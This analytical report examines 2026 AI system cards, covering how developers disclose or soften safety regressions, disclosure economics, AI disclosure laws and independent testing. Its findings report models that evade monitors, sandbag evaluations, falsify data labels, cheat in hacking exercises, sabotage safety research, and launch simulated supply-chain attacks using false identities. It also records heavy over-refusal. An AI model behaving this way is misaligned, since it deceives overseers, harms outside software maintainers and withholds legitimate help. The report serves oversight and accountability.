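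The evidence from the coding simulation is stronger. OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in simulated and real traffic, which suggests that the simulation was not prompting this reasoning. The gap between Astra's 9.6% and the original traffic's 0.76% does not necessarily contradict this, because those figures measure awareness of a test, which is narrower than metagaming, and the original traffic came from a mix of models. Neither comparison covers reasoning that the models did not write down.

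### What survives

The two kinds of evidence for Astra have different weaknesses. The tests of warnings, blocked commands and workplace tasks measure what the model did, so a less revealing chain of thought should have little effect on the results, but the model may recognise them as tests. The coding simulation is harder to recognise as a test, but its grader relied on the chain of thought. A critic could dismiss both sets of results only by assuming that both problems were large.

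Within the simulation, though, neither effect has to be very large. If unstated awareness had prevented about a third of Astra's serious misbehaviour, and the grader had missed about a third more of the rest than it did for Sol, the measured rate would fall by 53% (0.685 × 0.685 ≈ 0.47). Astra's tendency to write less would contribute to both effects by hiding awareness and misbehaviour.

The warnings test, which OpenAI wrote after training, is the most persuasive result for Astra, partly because Astra still worked around the barrier in 19% of runs. A model that recognised every test and behaved well for the grader would not have failed that often. The fall from 64% is large enough that some of it is probably real, and the workplace results also suggest an improvement.

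Astra therefore probably oversteps less often than Sol in ordinary work, which benefits users. The 53% figure is better read as an upper estimate of the fall in serious misbehaviour in coding, because the most likely detection errors would exaggerate the fall. The broader claim that Astra is "better aligned" also covers how it behaves when it expects no one to check, and OpenAI's tests provide little evidence about that.

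OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with data it already has, by grading the same 54,218 pairs of runs on actions and final answers alone. Monitors detect more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's when they see only those, so any bias would probably make Astra look worse. If Astra still received far fewer serious flags, its shorter and less revealing reasoning could not explain the difference.

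## Why developers disclose or play down regressions, and what the law requires

If OpenAI regraded its Astra runs without the chain of thought and disliked the result, it could keep that result private. Developers choose most of what goes into their cards, and economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s. Their first proof that hiding bad news doesn't work relies on conditions that system cards mostly don't meet.

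### Why silence should give a developer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist selling boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may reveal as little as it likes but may not lie. If the label gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best by stating the true number.

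Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can show or withhold several pieces of data about a product. His proof requires that showing the data costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes by the Stanford economist Smith, illustrates the process with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more disclose theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and the students above 2.45 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain.

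If readers of system cards judged a developer that published nothing about deception as harshly as one with the worst possible score, nearly every developer would publish its results.

### The developer that may not have run the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when rivals could not use it. One of his explanations is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it.

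For example, suppose there are 100 developers and one test, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every score equally likely. Half of the developers run the test, and each of those publishes its score only if it is higher than T, the score readers would assume for a developer that publishes nothing.

The silent group has two parts. The 50 developers that ran no test would have averaged 0.5. A further 50 × T developers ran it, scored below T and kept quiet, and they average T/2. If readers reason correctly, T equals the average of the whole silent group:

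T = (50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) ÷ (50 + 50T)

The solution is T = 0.414, so developers that scored below this stay silent. In general, if a share p of developers ran no test, Smith's equilibrium condition gives T = √p ÷ (1 + √p) for scores of this kind.

| Developers that ran the test | Tested developers stay silent below | Developers hiding a result | Silent developers in total | Chance that a silent developer is hiding something |
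|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.41 | 21 | 71 | 29% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.24 | 22 | 32 | 68% |
| 99 of 100 | 0.09 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

As the share of developers who run a test rises from half to nine in ten, the number hiding a result hardly changes, but a developer's silence becomes much stronger evidence that it is hiding one. Hiding becomes rare only when almost all developers run the test.

A behaviour that a developer measured in its previous card belongs near the bottom of the table, because outsiders know the developer has a test for it. The missing "epistemic bias" result in the revised Grok 4.6 card is therefore more suspicious than a missing result for a behaviour that no developer has ever reported. New kinds of misbehaviour belong near the top, where readers learn little from a missing result. A developer could let readers spot these omissions too by publishing a list of its tests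 before it runs them, much as OpenAI's researchers filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance.

Even with such a list, two other assumptions would be a problem. One is that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts a seller who states that a box holds ten oranges, which anyone can count, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check the doctor's claim, because "best" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "better aligned" resembles the doctor's claim. Its count of 34 flags on 54,218 tasks has a definite meaning, like the number of oranges, but outsiders can't check it.

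The other assumption is that readers are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold a piece of information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get very little feedback, since they seldom learn what a developer left out.

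### Pressures towards candour

Developers still publish a good deal of bad news about their models. Company managers also disclose bad news about their businesses, and Smith reports that economic models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do it. Those models assume that managers care only about the current share price. But managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news, or worry about the effect on customers.

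Reputation has commercial value for AI developers too. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that evidence of how a model behaves can win customers in health care and government, where mistakes have serious consequences. He thinks that Anthropic's publication of its safety policy probably led other developers to publish similar ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that each disclosure leaves a record that outsiders can check later claims against. A developer that publishes the rate of a behaviour for one model will find it harder to leave that rate out for the next.

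A developer also gains little by hiding faults that its customers will notice anyway. In 2025, GPT-4o became so sycophantic that users noticed, and OpenAI published an account of what went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed instructions was likely to become known in the same way, because people notice when an agent deletes the wrong virtual machines. This incentive to disclose is much weaker for subtler faults. As Chan points out, a user may not recognise that a model has manipulated them.

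Staff are often the first to see a regression because they use new models before anyone else. Several of the worst examples in the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 came from work inside the two companies. Staff can also make a regression public. When OpenAI researchers told the press they were worried about Astra's monitorability, they did not contradict the company, because it had already disclosed the decline. The same quotations would have caused a scandal if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

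### Pressures against it

A fixed release date is probably the most common pressure. Chan warns that tight deadlines can reduce the quality of tests, and the card may also be late or missing when developers run out of time. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model was available. Buyers had to choose without that information, though neither case shows that the company was hiding a regression.

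Disclosure can also help rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that details about a company's internal models can reveal its research strategy or an unannounced training run. Details about safeguards can help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. The researchers think a developer can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying publication or showing the sensitive parts only to trusted outsiders. They concede that summaries cannot remove the risk that a regulator finds the company's practices worrying.

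Developers also have a simpler, commercial reason to play down regressions. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 22 September 2026, and a customer choosing between them could read both cards. If one company admits a decline, that gives the other a selling point, even if the other's model has the same fault and was never tested for it.

A company that is raising money or preparing to go public has a reason to play down bad news, because investors will pay less after hearing it. But securities laws punish false statements to investors, so the company has more incentive to use vague wording than to lie outright.

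Governments can do more damage than rivals or investors. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the US government issued an emergency export control directive, citing immediate national security concerns. According to Simula, the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by shutting the models down for all users. Simula doesn't link the directive to anything in the card, but other developers could see how much a company can lose when officials become alarmed.

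### Whether cards will get worse

These pressures are likely to grow as models become more powerful, so cards may become less reliable. The more dangerous a model is, the more its developer has to overstate the evidence to call the risk low. Governments that are already worried may respond to a frank card by slowing the company down, and in a close race a delay of a few months could be enough for it to lose its lead. The company would then have reason to withhold information from officials, the public and even its own staff.

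The quality of system cards could also fall without any intent to mislead. Developers increasingly use AI models to run tests and help write up the results. This is dangerous when a model's work is flawed but good enough to pass. Plainly bad work is fairly harmless because nobody relies on it. Faster releases could push developers to test early snapshots instead of the final model, and would leave outsiders less time to read each card. More of the safety argument may also depend on trade secrets that outsiders cannot examine.

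Other changes would tend to make the cards more reliable. AI models can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than people can, and higher stakes give everyone more reason to take the cards seriously. The evidence from the 2026 cards is mixed so far. OpenAI's opening summaries became more informative during the year, while Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

Outsiders who want better cards can make things worse if they punish candour. If critics attack one developer for a sloppy card more harshly than another for publishing none, then publishing none is the safer policy, and other developers will copy it.

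Disclosure theory gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Smith also covers models in which a firm pays a cost whenever it discloses, and criticism acts like such a cost when it falls only on developers who publish. If every developer has run the test and scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, developers that score below twice the cost stay silent. A cost of 0.05 therefore silences a tenth of developers, and a cost of 0.1 silences a fifth.

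Critics can avoid this by also naming the competitors that stay silent. When a developer admits to a mistake in training, a reviewer can explain why it matters and add that a named rival, whose model may be more dangerous, has not disclosed whether it made the same mistake.

### How wording softens a regression

A developer that publishes a regression still chooses how to present it. In the GPT-5.6 summary, OpenAI placed the rise in overstepping below the statement that the models do not reach its highest level of cybersecurity risk, and qualified the rise with "though absolute rates remain low".

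OpenAI uses that reassurance, in slightly different words, at least four times in the card. For disallowed sexual content, it also reports that the rate rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, so readers can judge the size of the rise. For severe actions by coding agents, it calls the rate low without stating it in the text. At the 0.135% rate OpenAI measured in September, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about 14 severe flags a day, and whether that is low depends on what the agents can delete.

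A developer can also dismiss a regression before reporting it. In the section on misaligned behaviour in chat, OpenAI lists two statistically significant changes, both improvements. It then says it does not consider "the increases" particularly high-risk, because invented facts are very rare and the grader for them is imprecise. The text has not mentioned any increases before this, so readers have to work out from the reassurance, or from a chart, that invented facts appear to have become more common.

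Statistical language can also play down regressions. For tests with images, OpenAI writes that "Minor regressions are not statistically significant" but gives no sample sizes. On extremism, GPT-5.5 scored 0.986 and the cheapest new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.966. If each score is the unweighted share of one fixed set of requests that the model passed, the set must contain at least 552 requests, and a set of about 555 would fit all seven scores in the extremism row. With a set of that size, GPT-5.5 would have failed 8 requests and Luna 19.

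A gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Luna's decline counts as significant under the looser 10% rule that OpenAI applied to its simulations in the same card. OpenAI's dismissal is still defensible, because the table has twelve comparisons with GPT-5.5, and one result at the 5% level is unremarkable among twelve. But OpenAI should explain why it applied the looser rule to some results and not to others.

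OpenAI describes its jailbreak results, "including regressions when compared to previous models", as "directional rather than definitive". This caution is reasonable because the test was still changing. OpenAI singles out regressions, but the same caution should apply equally to improvements.

The opening pages also give figures for improvements but report regressions without them. In the GPT-5.6 summary, OpenAI states that its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, but it gives no figure for the rise in overstepping. In the overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI reports roughly half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol, but it gives no figure for the fall in monitorability.

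### Simula's comparison of the cards

A team led by Michael Riegler at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety carried out the most direct outside study of these habits. It compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team assessed how open the documents were, whether outsiders could verify the results and how the companies reported them, but did not test the models.

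Anthropic did better than both rivals on comparisons with competitors' models. But Simula concluded that Anthropic had overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated how serious its safety regressions were. The reviewers called its handling of those regressions the clearest sign that Anthropic had made the model look better than the evidence showed.

They also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This is probably the safeguard on developing leading language models, which Anthropic later replaced with one that hands the request to an Opus model. Under the earlier safeguard, users who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had regressed or Anthropic had deliberately held it back.

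Anthropic included the decline in handling suicide and self-harm in its executive summary, though without figures. Simula's criticism that Anthropic reported these regressions under a reassuring headline is therefore only partly right.

The reviewers call the problem industry-wide, and OpenAI's three main cards of 2026 support this to different degrees. The GPT-5.6 summary matches the reviewers' criticism almost word for word. The introduction to the GPT-5.5 card is worse, because it mentions no regressions.

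The Astra overview does not fit it, because the decline in monitorability has its own numbered point. OpenAI adds there that Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI softens this by noting that the findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

The overview candidly reports the fall in serious flags under point 3 and the fall in monitorability under point 5, but it doesn't mention that the second casts doubt on the first.

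### What the law requires

Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require a seller to disclose. The new AI laws include some rules of both kinds, but these mainly cover severe risks.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Maximum penalty | Does it cover everyday regressions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A public report with each new frontier model, including a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | $1 million per violation | No |
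| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the behaviour relates to a systemic risk |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside testers. A system card can serve as this report.

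The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A model that becomes more sycophantic or deletes users' files more often falls well short of that definition. A drop in monitorability might qualify if the developer assesses it as a step towards loss of control.

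SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of material they removed. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to missing and incomplete reports as well as false ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for the main duties.

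The law does not require developers to compare a model with its predecessor. A developer can comply by reporting that a risk is low, even if the risk was lower a year earlier. People could also dispute whether updates released under an old name, such as the later snapshots of GPT-5.5, meet the condition that a modification be substantial.

Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 also covers models that companies use internally. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, but the law does not specify which details the summaries must contain or what the public can see.

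New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state can seek penalties from developers that fail to file reports or make false statements. The act covers the same severe risks as California's law, so it adds little for someone checking whether a chatbot lies more than its predecessor.

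The EU comes closest to covering everyday behaviour. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model and publish a summary only if that helps to manage a systemic risk. The code names four such risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

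In Chan's reading, signatories must give the AI Office their model spec, the document that describes how they intend a model to behave. They may also have to document how well the model follows the parts that bear on a systemic risk. Those parts could include honesty, because deception is related to manipulation. A tripled rate of lying under pressure might therefore have to be reported to the AI Office, though the public would not necessarily see it. Chan thinks there is probably no such duty for behaviour unrelated to any systemic risk.

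The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than the American penalties.

US government purchasing rules directly cover one everyday behaviour, because an executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully. Chan notes that agencies may ask vendors about anything the vendors have done that affects accuracy. This helps the agencies but does not require vendors to publish anything.

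Higher penalties may reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes the buyer damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often as the damages or the chance of being caught rose. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. Under the AI laws, penalties go to governments, not customers, so the effect may not carry over. Vague wording is a more realistic danger. Chan worries that developers under pressure to show that a model follows its spec will write vaguer specs or drop the behaviours that are hardest to achieve.

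Illinois SB 315 takes a different approach by requiring audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records can see which tests the company ran but did not report, which a reader of the card cannot. How much this helps with everyday regressions depends on what the audits cover. If auditors check only how a company handles severe risks, a developer could pass despite having many unpublished results on sycophancy and lying.

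## What outside testers can confirm before release

Until audits of that kind begin, the main independent check on a system card is testing by organisations that developers invite to examine a model before release. These testers have found serious misbehaviour that the developer's own tests did not show. They find it much harder to confirm that a model behaves well, because they get little time with it and cannot see the private traffic behind many of the developers' claims.

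### Who tests, and on what terms

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its models. It said it reports their findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. One respondent would not name the outside organisations it used.

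Government testers also need the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can decide which model snapshot testers get, how long they have it, and whether they may read its chain of thought.

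OpenAI gave Apollo three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. On two of those days, Apollo could run the model at high volume and read its chain of thought. OpenAI calls this version representative of the released model, but Apollo could not compare the two before release. Apollo had been similarly rushed when testing Claude Opus 4.6.

Testers also differ in how freely they can publish. AISI publishes its own reports, and Apollo published a longer account of its work on GPT-5 than OpenAI did. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on the same model because OpenAI had shared confidential information with METR. A tester may therefore have to give up some independence to get deeper access.

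### Apollo's three days with Astra

Apollo tested Astra in six environments designed to bring out strategic deception and sabotage. In one of them, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

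Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra produced no false labels in these runs. At its earlier rate it would have produced about 34, so the explanation almost certainly changed its behaviour.

In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Because this was so common and Apollo had so little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

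That caution is right for the model as a whole, but Astra very probably falsifies labels less often than Sol on this task. Even if Astra mentioned a test in half of the 10,000 runs and all 17 false labels came from the other half, the rate in that half would be only about 0.34%. For Astra to be as dishonest as Sol whenever it did not suspect a test, it would have to have suspected one in all but about 47 of the runs. Apollo could not establish in three days how far the improvement extends to other kinds of deception.

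Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of being evaluated with that of the older GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned being evaluated in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. Forkast cites figures from Apollo's earlier work of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for Sol. A different snapshot, reasoning setting or set of scenarios could explain the gap between the two GPT-5.5 figures. Outside testers' results are evidently no easier to compare across cards than the developers' own.

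An earlier Apollo Research report, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, has a clearer comparison with a predecessor. It found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, but still sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises, and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how much it deceived, so a tester using different instructions could get a different rate.

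### AISI's test of out-of-scope attacks

AISI based its main test of Astra on recent cases in which AI agents attacked real open-source software. These cases probably include one of AISI's own exercises, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

In the new test, the model works on a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulate the whole environment, generating the response to every command, so an attack cannot reach anyone.

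When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it used false identities to deceive simulated developers and tried to get malicious code into their projects. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), but users don't always think to give such clear instructions.

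OpenAI published these results in the Astra card but gave no rates for earlier models, so readers could not tell whether Astra was better or worse than Sol. AISI published a comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the card. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

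Astra's 29.2% is more than twice the 12% in the card, so AISI must have used different runs or counted attacks differently. It may have focused on scenarios that were more likely to provoke an attack, since the card mentions such a subset.

The comparison may also rest on a small sample. If AISI ran each model the same number of times, both percentages would fit as few as 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, though many larger numbers would fit too. With 48 runs each, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 15 times Sol's. The increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol would be less certain, because chance would produce a gap of three attacks about one time in four.

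### Why the results point in opposite directions

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the company's "most aligned model" and cites the planted-target test, in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, objects that OpenAI left the outside testers' findings out of the launch post. None of the seven points in the card's safety overview mentions them either.

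OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be correct, because OpenAI and AISI tempted the model in different ways. In OpenAI's test, the model could steal an answer from the test's own infrastructure, which resembles the cheating that Astra's training penalised. In AISI's test, it could attack software belonging to someone else. Astra may have learned to avoid the first behaviour but not the second. Unclear instructions are only part of the explanation, since OpenAI's planted target was also implicitly off limits.

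Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so it may have completed more attacks partly because fewer of its attempts failed. But AISI found that Astra more often carried out unsanctioned attack activity in general than the older models did, which suggests that skill does not explain the whole increase. More completed attacks would mean more harm, whatever the cause.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking (81%), while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI's automated reply told the model to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval. Astra therefore arguably received something close to permission, which the older models did not. But it sometimes went ahead after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, and such a reply hardly seems to authorise attacks on strangers.

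Awareness of being tested could also push the two results in opposite directions, because a model might be more careful around a possible trap and less careful where nothing seems real. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted genuine mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But AISI points out that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before earlier security incidents.

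Making a test environment more realistic carries risks. OpenAI explains that in the exercise that led to attacks on the live internet, AISI had allowed real internet access to bring conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Simulating the internet for Astra protected outsiders but gave the model more clues that it was being tested. Even a closed environment can reveal who the tester is if it contains real tools. In an April experiment listed among AISI's publications, an agent in such an environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

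AISI's result is evidence of a regression from Sol to Astra in one dangerous behaviour. It doesn't cancel out the improvements OpenAI measured in office work or Apollo's result on false labels, but it makes "better aligned" too broad a description of what testers had found by the time of release.

### AISI's tests of sabotage and cheating

AISI also tests whether models sabotage AI safety research when they work inside a simulated AI company. It found no unprompted sabotage by Astra and very few refusals to help. OpenAI includes AISI's warning that this test and the supply-chain test cover only a small range of bad behaviour.

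AISI's findings on Claude Mythos 5 were less favourable. Simula's review of Anthropic's card noted that the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. That ratio is a serious warning, but its practical importance depends on the underlying rates and the number of runs. Even if two models behaved identically, a result of seven cases against one, in 100 runs each, would occur by chance more than one time in twenty.

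A tester that works with several developers can also run the same test on all of their models. In July 2026, The Decoder reported how often AISI had caught five models cheating in hacking exercises:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If AISI ran each model about 475 times, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The test therefore provides no clear evidence that Sol cheats more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI did find that Sol oversteps more often, but in everyday coding, so the two results are compatible.

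### Where outsiders agreed with the developers

Outside testing supports OpenAI's claim that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks for testing AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from competitions it had held earlier in 2026. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases and against Sol in 27.0%. In OpenAI's own test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

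Both tests show a large improvement, though they count successes differently. Gray Swan's attacks predated the release of both models, so nobody had written them for only one of them. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the result doesn't isolate what Astra would do without them.

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report and agreed that the risk was very low, but it was largely judging an argument built on Anthropic's own evidence. Its review of Claude Opus 5.5 did not cover alignment.

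In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models avoided many factual errors by declining to answer, refusing up to 70% of the questions in some tests. Competitors have the expertise to find each other's weaknesses and little reason to hide them, but these tests came too late to affect the decision to release the models.

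### Success is easier to confirm than failure

Outsiders can be more certain about what a model or product can do than about how it tends to behave. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, it found two new security flaws. Combined with a way to hijack the agent, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time. One working attack was enough to show that the flaws mattered, and OpenAI could then fix them.

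The same applies to AISI's hacking tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI disclosed that a misconfiguration had given the models an easier start than it intended, and the network had no human defenders. These flaws limit what the result implies about real companies, but the two newer models clearly did something Sol could not.

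A low score is harder to interpret, because a model may be unable to do a task or unwilling to show that it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes conflicting outside results on biology. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra. But among the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and declines. Two experts also thought the new model was weak at coming up with biological threats.

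thezvi's best explanation is that the model sensed the tests and did not try its hardest. He also sees possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio and in some work for AISI. That is a reasonable suspicion, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. But testers who use different questions and methods can also get different results from a model that is trying equally hard each time.

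### What deeper access would change

Some weaknesses in pre-release testing would be simple to fix. Testers could have weeks instead of days, receive the exact snapshot that will go on sale, and get the same access to the predecessor as to the new model. With that access, Apollo could have compared Astra's reasoning directly with Sol's. If OpenAI had also published AISI's rates for Sol and GPT-5.5 in the card, waiting for them if necessary, readers would have known on the day of release about the apparent regression in supply-chain attacks.

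Testers would also need the right to publish without the developer's approval, except for details that could help attackers. This right matters most when a result is unwelcome to the developer. A government institute has an advantage because it doesn't depend on the developer for income, but it still depends on the developer for early access.

Audits could also examine the developer's own evidence. In July, AISI described how its staff had attacked the internal monitors of leading AI companies to find weaknesses. Auditors with similar access could check whether the monitor used in OpenAI's coding simulation missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

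To find serious cases the monitor missed, outside testers would need to do more than read transcripts at random. If the monitor missed 34 serious cases, as many as it flagged in Astra's 54,218 runs, an auditor who read 5,000 of the remaining transcripts would find about three of them. It would be more efficient to concentrate on runs where Astra wrote little reasoning or used credentials, and to have several independent monitors search the rest.

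In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and see results left out of the card, which would ease the limits on time and access. They could also become dependent on the company they are meant to check. How much they improve the cards will depend on who pays them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish criticism without its approval. In November, the outside results thezvi described from the GPT-6.2 card still came from separate organisations such as AISI, SecureBio and Irregular.

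### What outsiders can verify now

Outside testers can most easily check a claim when they can write the test themselves. They can do little to check claims based on a company's internal traffic, however careful the company's work.

| Developer's claim | Can outsiders verify it now? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol | Yes, on known attacks | Attacks designed specifically against Astra |
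| Astra is less deceptive than Sol | Partly: Apollo found a large fall on one task | More tasks, and a model that does not recognise them as tests |
| Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol | Partly, and AISI found the opposite in its supply-chain test | A more realistic environment that remains safe |
| Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's | Only with access to both models' reasoning | Equal access to the predecessor |
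| Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags in simulated coding | No | OpenAI's internal tasks, transcripts and monitor |
| Forecasts from past ChatGPT conversations match later behaviour | No | Private conversations from before and after release |
| Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters only rarely inside Anthropic | No | Anthropic's internal logs |

OpenAI could let outsiders verify the 53% figure without publishing anyone's code. An outside tester working on OpenAI's systems could choose a random sample of the tasks, run both models and grade the results with the tester's own monitor. The tester would need to publish only the totals and a description of the method.

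## What re-testing and incidents show after release

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it without the developer's invitation. They can send the same requests to the new model and its predecessor, grade both sets of replies in the same way, and see which model did worse. Incidents can also reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can check whether a behaviour became more or less common more easily than they can check the rates in a card. Developers keep many of their prompts and grader instructions private, so outsiders have to write their own, and different prompts will give different rates.

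Outsiders test the finished product, while OpenAI tests for disallowed content with its safeguards off. Outsiders can therefore miss a decline in the model's own behaviour if a new filter hides it.

The predecessor may also be unavailable, because developers withdraw old models or replace the snapshot behind a name. Comparison is then impossible unless somebody tested the old version before then. In an extreme case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not query the main model in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. For models on general sale, outsiders can prepare for this by running a fixed set of prompts at every launch and saving the replies. They can then grade old and new replies with the same grader, even years later.

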